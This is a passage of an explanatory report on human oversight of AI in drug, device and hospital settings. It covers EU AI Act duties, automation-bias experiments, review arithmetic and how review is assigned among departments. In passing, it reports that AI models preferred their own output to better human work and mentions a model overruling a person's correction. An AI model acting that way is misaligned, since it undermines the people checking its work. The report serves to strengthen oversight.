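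| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert or AI-assisted surgical navigation | Yes | Medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Simple health software in the lowest device class | No | The maker assesses it alone |
| AI that sorts side-effect reports or complaints | No | Not part of a listed product or a listed use |
| AI that drafts procedures or classes deviations | No | The same |
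| AI that screens job applicants | Yes | Listed use |
| AI that rates employees' performance | Yes | Listed use |

A quality department might not expect the last row to apply to it. Annex III, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. A company could therefore have a complaint sorter that is not high-risk and a high-risk AI that scores the people who check the sorter.

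Vial inspection is harder to classify. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. AI that looks for cracks therefore seems to be a safety component, while AI that looks for smudged labels does not. Even so, most of the Act's duties would probably not apply directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I that exempts it from them. The Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. These must reflect the maker's duties on design, quality systems and incident reporting, but do not have to reflect the user's duties in Article 26. For a filling line, the EU's draft Annex 22 is therefore likely to matter more than the AI Act.

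### What the maker has to build

The European Commission's online copy of the amended Act has a page for each article. *Article 14* lists what the maker must enable an overseer to do. The examples are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | For a sepsis alert, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that nobody has tested it on children, and seeing the number of alerts per ward |
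| Remain aware of automation bias | Seeing on the screen how many sepsis cases the alert misses |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 14 does not mean a 14% chance of sepsis |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismissing an alert without asking a manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pausing the alerts on a ward, with a prompt to return to regular bedside checks |

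The maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. Suppose the instructions require a nurse to assess every alert within 30 minutes. The hospital must follow them, so the maker has in effect decided part of the hospital's staffing. For this reason, a hospital should read the instructions before it buys the system.

Article 17 requires the maker to run a documented quality system that covers testing, data management, changes to the AI, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The quality system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of these. The article doesn't specify which department does what. A device maker can add these elements to the quality system it already has.

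A hospital doesn't need such a quality system under the Act unless it becomes a provider. That can happen if its IT team turns a general-purpose chatbot into a diagnostic tool. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's maker must then share technical documents and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If it had, the hospital could have all the duties of a provider without any right to the chatbot maker's help.

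### One malfunction, from the ward to the authorities

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also sets out what the organisation must do when something goes wrong.

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital laboratory changes the unit it uses to report lactate, a blood value that rises in sepsis. A dangerous result that used to appear as 36 now appears as 4. The sepsis alert classifies it as normal and does not fire for several patients with sepsis, one of whom dies.

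The hospital controls this input, so it must make sure the data suits the alert's purpose. It must also monitor the alert as the instructions describe and, where relevant, pass what it learns to the maker. Under *Article 72*, the maker must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. One hospital may put three missed cases down to bad luck, but the maker can check whether other hospitals have had the same problem.

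If the hospital has reason to believe that using the alert as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The risk has to go beyond what is reasonable for such a product, so a few more false alarms would not normally be enough. But a senior clinician can't choose to tolerate drift if the alert may present such a risk.

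The death is probably also a serious incident. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, includes death, serious harm to health and the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The hospital must immediately inform the maker, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Under Article 73, a maker must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The maker can send an incomplete report first. By comparison, most US device reports are due within 30 days.

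But for medical devices, the article limits these reports to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The maker would report the death under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own deadlines, and would not have to report it again under the AI Act.

The Act's main addition to device reporting may therefore concern bias. If the alert missed sepsis much more often in one ethnic group, the maker might have to report that as a breach of the rules against discrimination. Lawyers could dispute whether an unintended difference is a breach.

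The exception appears in Article 73 but not in Article 26, so on a literal reading the hospital must report the death to the AI authority even though the maker need not. Hospitals would benefit from guidance on this. The Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025 and published a draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

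After reporting an incident under Article 73, the maker must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The maker must tell the authorities before changing the AI in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Otherwise, an engineer who fixes the unit error overnight could destroy the evidence. The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months, which should help to show what data the alert received and when.

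### Dates and changes after the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws, such as those on medical devices, can replace some AI Act duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on plans for monitoring after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk products, including medical devices |

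The last two dates cover Articles 14, 17 and 26. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which formally began to apply in August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so these two articles probably have little effect on device makers before 2028.

Many devices will stay outside the Act for longer. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives makers a reason to leave old designs alone, even though a model that hasn't been updated for years may well have drifted.

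Unlike machinery, medical devices remain fully under the Act. The Commission can limit the Act's duties where device law already imposes equivalent ones, but only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It could therefore reduce the maker's duties to design for oversight, but not the hospital's duty to assign capable people to carry it out.

The Omnibus also weakened the rule on staff training, which covers all AI systems, including a drug company's document tools. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems did not change.

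The Omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI. A drug company could rely on it to check a side-effect classifier, under the same conditions.

### Standards for quality systems and oversight

Articles 14 and 17 state the required results and leave the methods to technical standards. A maker that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for the postponement.

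EN 18286, the first standard to appear, covers the quality system in Article 17. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication in July, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives October as the publication date. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the presumption of conformity applies only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, so a maker should check for that citation before relying on the standard.

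The other standards for high-risk systems, including any on human oversight, were still in development in October. A device maker can already organise its paperwork around a published standard, but none defines, for example, how to show that a nurse can interpret a sepsis score. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, which could spare device makers duplicate work.

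### Can the overseer succeed?

The main criticism of these articles is that they put a person in charge of oversight without ensuring that the person can do it. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

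The Act requires makers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the legal implications of this requirement. Awareness may not change much, because professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI as often as a fair one despite a warning.

Authority and support are legal requirements too. Suppose an alert goes off 60 times in a 12-hour shift and each assessment takes ten minutes, which adds up to ten hours of work. If the hospital gives the job to a nurse who also has six patients, it has named an overseer without providing the necessary support, and it is in breach of Article 26. It is also in breach if the nurse has a stop button but needs a manager's permission to press it, because the nurse then lacks the necessary authority. The nurse, or a union, could use the article to demand more staff.

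This is good evidence that the Act requires more than a name on a form. It is a weaker guarantee of adequate support, because the Act doesn't define "necessary" and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. An outside body will usually assess a device's oversight design and the maker's quality system before sale, but the Act requires no such check of the hospital's staffing. Inadequate support may therefore be discovered only after a patient has been harmed.

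Guidelines could help, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue them. However, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus's changes mostly cosmetic.

Even a well-supported nurse can't detect every problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Article 26 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a hospital can assign a nurse to the alerts, an analyst to the monthly figures and a senior clinician to the decision to suspend. It would be harder to argue that the nurse alone is enough, because the lactate error would look to her like a quiet shift.

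## Experiments on how well people check AI output

A nurse who has the time, training and authority that Article 26 requires may still accept a wrong output. Experimenters can measure how often this happens because they plant the errors and know how many there are.

### How many errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers on a task much like ordinary office work. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to accept or reject a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from each table. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in connection with automation bias.

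How often people caught an error depended on what they needed to know.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Most people missed the third kind of error even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct output. In one table, 79% of people rejected the AI's figure, which was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Similarly, a complaint clerk might spot a mistyped batch number but miss a wrong medical judgement.

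Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference to how well people checked the AI's output. Showing them three wrong figures at the start, which might have made them suspicious, made no difference either. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. For a company, the kind of error that increases matters more than overall accuracy. If a clerk can confirm an AI's "not a complaint" with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it, the company will probably miss more real complaints.

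Wrong AI advice misleads doctors as well as online workers, who have little stake in the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with correct advice scored 84.9%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors with correct advice.

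Only about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice made them perform worse than they would have without it.

In one experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60.0% of those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with AI finished faster than the group without it.

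Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

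Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about. When experts did tasks like their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists and doctors above were also experts, but they reviewed simulated cases in which 30% or 50% of the advice was wrong, far more than a company would normally tolerate. Results vary so much that a company can't use published catch rates as an estimate of its own.

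### A reviewer who believes that errors are rare

Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer has the wrong idea of how often the AI errs. The reviewers were AI models, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief had nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the true figures in company filings. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

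Lijo planted one wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs, an error rate of 30%. When the reviewer had this rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo gave it a rate of 3% instead, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up those lines.

The reviewer acted sensibly under its instructions, because checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 10 hours amounts to an average loss of 18 minutes. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified helped little, and seven errors still got through.

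Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. But people also weigh effort against risk, so a similar effect seems likely. A company should therefore be careful about telling its reviewers that a tool is "97% accurate" if that number comes from the supplier's tests. It should give them an error rate measured on the company's own cases.

### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers also change answers that were right. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct, and c the share of correct outputs that they spoil. After review, the share of records that are wrong is:

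e(1 − d) + (1 − e)c

Suppose the AI gets 5% of 10,000 records wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong records but make 2% of the correct ones wrong. They correct 300 of the 500 wrong records and leave 200. They also introduce errors into 190 of the 9,500 correct records. That leaves 390 wrong records, or 3.9%, so review reduces the number of wrong records by only about a fifth.

The table keeps the same reviewers and changes the AI.

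| Wrong before review | Errors missed | Correct records spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 300 | 120 | 194 | 314 |
| 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more records than they spoil. If e is the share of records the AI gets wrong, d the share of those that reviewers correct, and c the share of correct records that they spoil, then ed must be greater than (1 − e)c. This means e must be greater than c ÷ (c + d), which here is 3.2%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the same reviewers add more errors than they remove.

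Reviewers also miss errors when they don't understand the subject. If an AI gets 5% of records wrong, reviewers who catch 82% of the errors, as the online workers did with mistyped numbers, would leave 2.8% of records wrong, including some they had wrongly changed. If they catch only 31%, as with the errors about rules, 5.4% would be wrong, more than with no review.

The 2% is an assumption, but people do overrule correct AI answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

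The formula gives all errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. If the 300 corrected records are serious side effects that the AI classified as non-serious, and the 190 records that reviewers made wrong are mild cases they changed to serious, the review is well worth doing. A company should therefore calculate each direction of error separately.

### Why routing worked in Swedish breast screening

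In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed both. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the numbers of readings in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

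| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, as the interim results had also shown, and found more cancers.

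The main reason is that the AI score was good at separating scans with cancer from scans without it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. About 7% of the women had a score of 10, and they had 208 of the 244 cancers found. Six of the cancers were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. A second radiologist could therefore add little for most women, and the trial kept the second reading where cancer was common.

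The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists first read each scan without these marks, but they knew the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted to use the bias this creates, expecting a high score to make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. This bias helps if the AI is usually right. In the test with simulated suggestions, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and relying on them did a lot of harm.

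The benefit to patients may be smaller than the difference between 80.5% and 73.8% implies. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings, and that reduction of 11 could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might have grown too slowly to cause harm. The trial also took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

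A quality department usually lacks several of the conditions that made this possible.

| Swedish trial | Typical complaint or side-effect team |
|---|---|
| Two people normally read each scan, so most scans could lose one reader and still have another | One person reads each case, so removing a reader leaves nobody |
| Biopsies, a cancer registry and two years of follow-up showed which cancers the readers had missed | Often nobody learns that a dismissed complaint was real |
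| Earlier studies had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among scans with a score of 10 | The company may have few old cases with reliable answers |
| One type of machine and one version of the AI | Forms, products and model versions change |
| 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year | A reviewer may see a particular kind of error a few times a year |

Vial inspection is the closest match to the trial because the images are uniform and a laboratory can open a vial to check its contents. A complaint team lacks these conditions and would have to create them. For example, two people could read every case for six months without seeing the AI's score, and settle their disagreements carefully. If nearly all the serious cases have high scores, the team could then do fewer second readings of low-scoring cases.

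The team could also copy the trial's safeguards. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read scans alone. The 306 scans that the AI failed to score in the interim period went to ordinary double reading. The researchers also monitored the share of women called back for more tests, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. Lång and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on the AI once it has a reputation for safety, so this monitoring should continue after launch.

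### Remedies for weak review

**Seeded errors.** A company can measure d by planting errors in the reviewers' queue. A coordinator takes finished cases, changes an answer in each in a realistic way and mixes them with the day's work. The reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones. After each decision, the coordinator records whether the reviewer caught the error and removes the case so that it can't reach the real safety database or a regulator. To measure c, an expert has to re-examine a sample of the answers that reviewers changed.

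The planted errors should include kinds that are difficult to catch. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which appeared twice in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. Lijo warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. A company can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its reviewers have missed before. It also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

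*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) and *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) measured automation bias by having participants estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers counted the cases in which someone changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. A company could count the same changes in its own reviews by having reviewers record their judgement before they see the AI's answer.

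Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is less certain as a remedy. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also judged first, yet some still switched to wrong answers, and more of them kept their own wrong answers. Judging first also means doing the work by hand, which would cancel most of the time the AI saves. It makes more sense for a sample of cases, or for decisions where a mistake could kill someone.

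A related idea is to hide the AI's answer when the AI is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased missed cases. The same problem could arise with the "undecided" vials in the EU's draft rules if inspectors take "undecided" to mean "probably fine".

**A second independent reader.** Two reviewers don't necessarily leave fewer errors than one; it depends on what happens when they disagree. The table assumes that the AI has an error rate of 5%, and that each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct answers, independently of one another.

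| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Two reviewers, and either can change the answer | 84% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to a change | 36% | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 65% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The last arrangement leaves half as many errors as a single reviewer does, and the third person reviews only about 610 of the 10,000 records. But the second arrangement may be the safest if missed errors are much worse than spoiled answers.

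These figures are optimistic because two reviewers who see the same AI suggestion do not judge it independently. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the suggestion has influenced both. Two reviewers who both lack the relevant knowledge will also miss the same errors.

The AI can be the independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI scored highly went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. This worked better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same study, one radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. A drug-safety team could do the same by having staff classify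 reports unaided and using the AI to pick out reports to reconsider. This would save little time, but the AI's errors could not mislead the first reader.

**Workload limits.** These experiments give little direct evidence of how much better people review when they have less to review, though some improvement seems obvious. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent and accuracy were almost uncorrelated, although people who took longer did somewhat better after adjustment for other factors. Extra time doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the rule. The effect of hurrying is clearer in Lijo's AI reviewer, which caught 32% of planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with all nine. A company could find its own limit by planting errors at different daily quotas and seeing where the catch rate starts to fall.

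An AI reviewer can read every record and doesn't get tired. The best evidence that it can help comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in AI reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on how three other AI models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues.

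The three models came from different families, which is probably important. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A model that reviews its own draft, or overrules a person's correction of it, is a poor choice of independent checker, although preferring its own work is not the same as missing an error in it. A different model may share some weaknesses, since developers train models on similar data. The company should therefore test an AI reviewer with seeded errors, as it would a person.

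### Two objections to relying on overseers

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, so requiring it makes matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, without anyone having to ask whether the algorithm should be used. Green wants institutions to justify using the algorithm in the first place and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

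This objection can be raised against the EU's draft Annex 22, which allows human review to replace some testing. Reviewers who remove only a fifth of the errors would make up for very little of the missing testing.

The Swedish trial shows that some oversight works, and having people do the whole job by hand may be worse, since they also make mistakes. Neither point refutes Green, because the Swedish researchers did what he asks for and tested the arrangement before recommending it. Gaube and colleagues similarly define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a company that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't claim that their oversight is effective.

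In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares this nominal overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

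In a quality system, the law holds the company responsible, as in the Purolea case, but the company can still blame its reviewers. If a reviewer approves 240 records in a shift and one turns out to be wrong, the easiest way to close the deviation is to write "human error" and retrain the reviewer.

A company that takes Elish's argument too far and names nobody as responsible may end up like the hospitals where each group assumed that another was watching for drift. A better response is to name a person, give them the power to slow or stop the system, and, after an error, investigate the conditions of the review as well as the reviewer. Seeded errors also help with that investigation. If the whole team catches only 60% of planted errors of the same kind, the person who missed a real one did no worse than colleagues would have, and retraining that person won't remove the cause.

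## Dividing review among quality assurance, IT and the business

A company that gives a named person the power to stop an AI system still has to decide who that should be. The earlier cases help because they show who noticed each problem and who could act on it.

| Case | Who noticed first | Who decided what to do | Who checked | Who could stop it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written procedures at Purolea | FDA investigators | The owner | Nobody adequately | The owner | A reviewer who knew the rules |
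| Deviation tool at a European drug company | The company, when it compared sites | The company, through change control | The quality team, one output at a time | Not reported | An early comparison of sites |
| Duplicate removal at a drug regulator | Testers, before routine use | The agency | Medical reviewers in some cases; audits planned | Not reported | Fully assigned roles for routine use |
| TruDi navigation system | Surgeons and patients, in unconfirmed reports | The company | FDA, from incomplete reports | The company, by recall; a surgeon, in one operation | Data to show whether the AI contributed |
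| Michigan sepsis alert | Nurses | The clinical AI committee | Not reported | The committee | An early count of alerts per patient |
| Care-management algorithm | Outside researchers | The maker, for the algorithm | Doctors, one patient at a time | The maker or the hospital | A comparison of illness by race |

In four of the six cases, the people who first noticed the problem were not formally responsible for reviewing the AI. These cases may exaggerate how often internal review fails, because a fault that a reviewer corrects the same day is rarely published. Still, a company needs a way for users to report problems, and someone whose job is to compare results over time and between groups.

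The EU's AI Act and draft Annex 22 leave much of the division of review to the organisation. The draft annex does not specify who stops the production line at night, and the AI Act lets a hospital choose who suspends a risky system.

### The quality unit clears everything

The strongest support for assigning review to quality assurance is the Purolea letter, in which FDA told the company that its quality unit must clear any output from an AI agent. The main advantage of this arrangement is independence, since the quality unit gains nothing from a faster line or a shorter queue. Inspectors also know which department to ask about a review.

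A US drug maker cannot always choose who does the review. Section 211.198 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the quality unit to review any complaint that a drug may have failed to meet its specifications. The wording was the same in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 211.198*. An AI can sort these complaints, but the quality unit must still review them.

At the tablet plant described earlier, clearing every output took 186 hours a day. Quality staff may also lack the expertise to judge whether a symptom is serious or a software change is harmless. *AI in GxP* (2026), a page from the consultancy ProPharma, describes oversight that "exists only on paper", in which the person approving an output lacks the expertise, source information, time or authority to find a mistake.

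Having the quality unit clear every AI output also depends on the unit working properly. Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, describes Purolea as a company that lacked a working quality unit and tried to fill the gap with AI. If that is right, requiring the unit's signature on every output would have achieved little there. The arrangement makes most sense at a plant with a competent quality unit and few AI outputs, most of them procedures.

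### The process owner decides and QA checks

Several practitioners prefer to make the business responsible. The blog post *Annex 11 Section 5.1 “Cooperation”* holds the process owner accountable for validating a system and using it in compliance with the rules. The blogger rejects the older division in which IT owns the system, quality owns compliance and the business only uses the tool. BioPharm International's *GxP Inspection-Ready AI Tools* (2026) recommends a business or model owner, an IT system owner and, for higher-risk uses, independent QA oversight. CIOMS also lets the process owner take over governance once an AI system is in routine use.

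These recommendations are weaker evidence than their number suggests. James Meckstroth wrote both the BioPharm International article and the ProPharma page, and he works for ProPharma, which sells AI compliance services. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems* supports the recommendations less directly, arguing that the right controls depend most on clearly defining the business process, which the process owner is usually best placed to do.

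The process owner knows the work and controls the number of reviewers, so they can respond quickly when something goes wrong. But they also pay for the reviewers, so any change that reduces review should need agreement from QA, which is free to criticise the daily decisions because it made none of them.

The law also allows only the qualified person to certify an EU batch, and AI can't currently replace that person's judgement, according to Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*. So a production director can be the process owner for vial inspection but can't certify the vials.

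### A central AI committee decides

CIOMS recommends that a cross-functional governance committee review the AI system at set intervals. BioPharm International suggests a similar AI board, and a committee paused the Michigan sepsis alert.

A committee is most useful when several departments depend on the same model. If a supplier's language model sorts complaints, codes side effects and drafts deviation reports, one update could affect all three tasks, and each process owner would see only part of the problem. A committee can also share a few data scientists among many systems and set consistent limits.

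A committee's disadvantage is its distance from the work. If it meets monthly and a fault starts the day after a meeting, a company with 1,200 complaints a month could process nearly all of them before the committee discusses the fault. Members may also assume that someone else is watching, as some hospital staff did. CIOMS suggests that companies may consider including the software vendor. A vendor can explain its product to the committee but shouldn't vote on whether to keep it running.

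Nobody appears to have compared the results of these three arrangements, and few companies have much experience to draw on. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports an audience poll in which 16% said their organisation used AI or automation in manufacturing documentation with formal governance and human review. Another 28% were running limited pilots.

A combination seems most sensible. The process owner would make daily decisions, the quality unit would make the decisions that the law reserves for it, and a committee would approve new uses and handle models that several departments share.

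### Who handles each signal

The table applies this combination to the five kinds of signal. Entries marked J are judgements, and the rest follow a law, a draft rule or a published recommendation.

| Signal | First reviewer | Accountable decision-maker | Independent check | Technical support | Time limit | Power to stop or restrict the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Drug-safety specialist | Safety physician for a case (J); EU qualified person for the safety system | QA | Data scientist | First reading in 1 working day (J); serious cases to EU authorities in 15 days | Qualified person or deputy (J) |
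| Quality | Operator or inspector on the shift (J) | Quality unit for a US batch; qualified person for an EU batch | Quality reviewer not involved in the decision | Process engineer and system owner (J) | Hold the stock within the shift (J); decide before release | Anyone on the shift (J) |
| Bias | Data scientist (J) | Safety physician or senior clinician (J) | QA (J) | System owner, who supplies the data (J) | Compare groups every quarter (J); act within 1 working day if the gap exceeds the limit (J) | The same clinician, for the affected group (J) |
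| Drift | Users, IT staff and data scientists | Process owner (J) | QA (J) | System owner | 1 working day (J) | Process owner, or clinician on duty in a hospital (J) |
| Complaint | Complaint specialist (J) | Process owner for a device (J); quality unit for a possible defect in a US drug | QA reviewer who did not handle it (J) | Engineer (J) | First reading in 2 working days (J); US device reports in 30 days, or 5 work days if urgent | Process owner (J) |

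The specialist reviews safety signals first because she has the patient's letter, and QA's check follows CIOMS guidance. The data scientist and the physician divide the work as they did for the side-effect classifier. The qualified person should have the power to stop the AI because that person is already responsible for the safety system.

The quality entries come mainly from the vial inspection case, where a shift worker may be the only person present when the machine fails. An engineer can find out why rejects have risen, and the system owner can check the software and settings. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the quality unit must approve production records before a US batch is released, which sets the final deadline.

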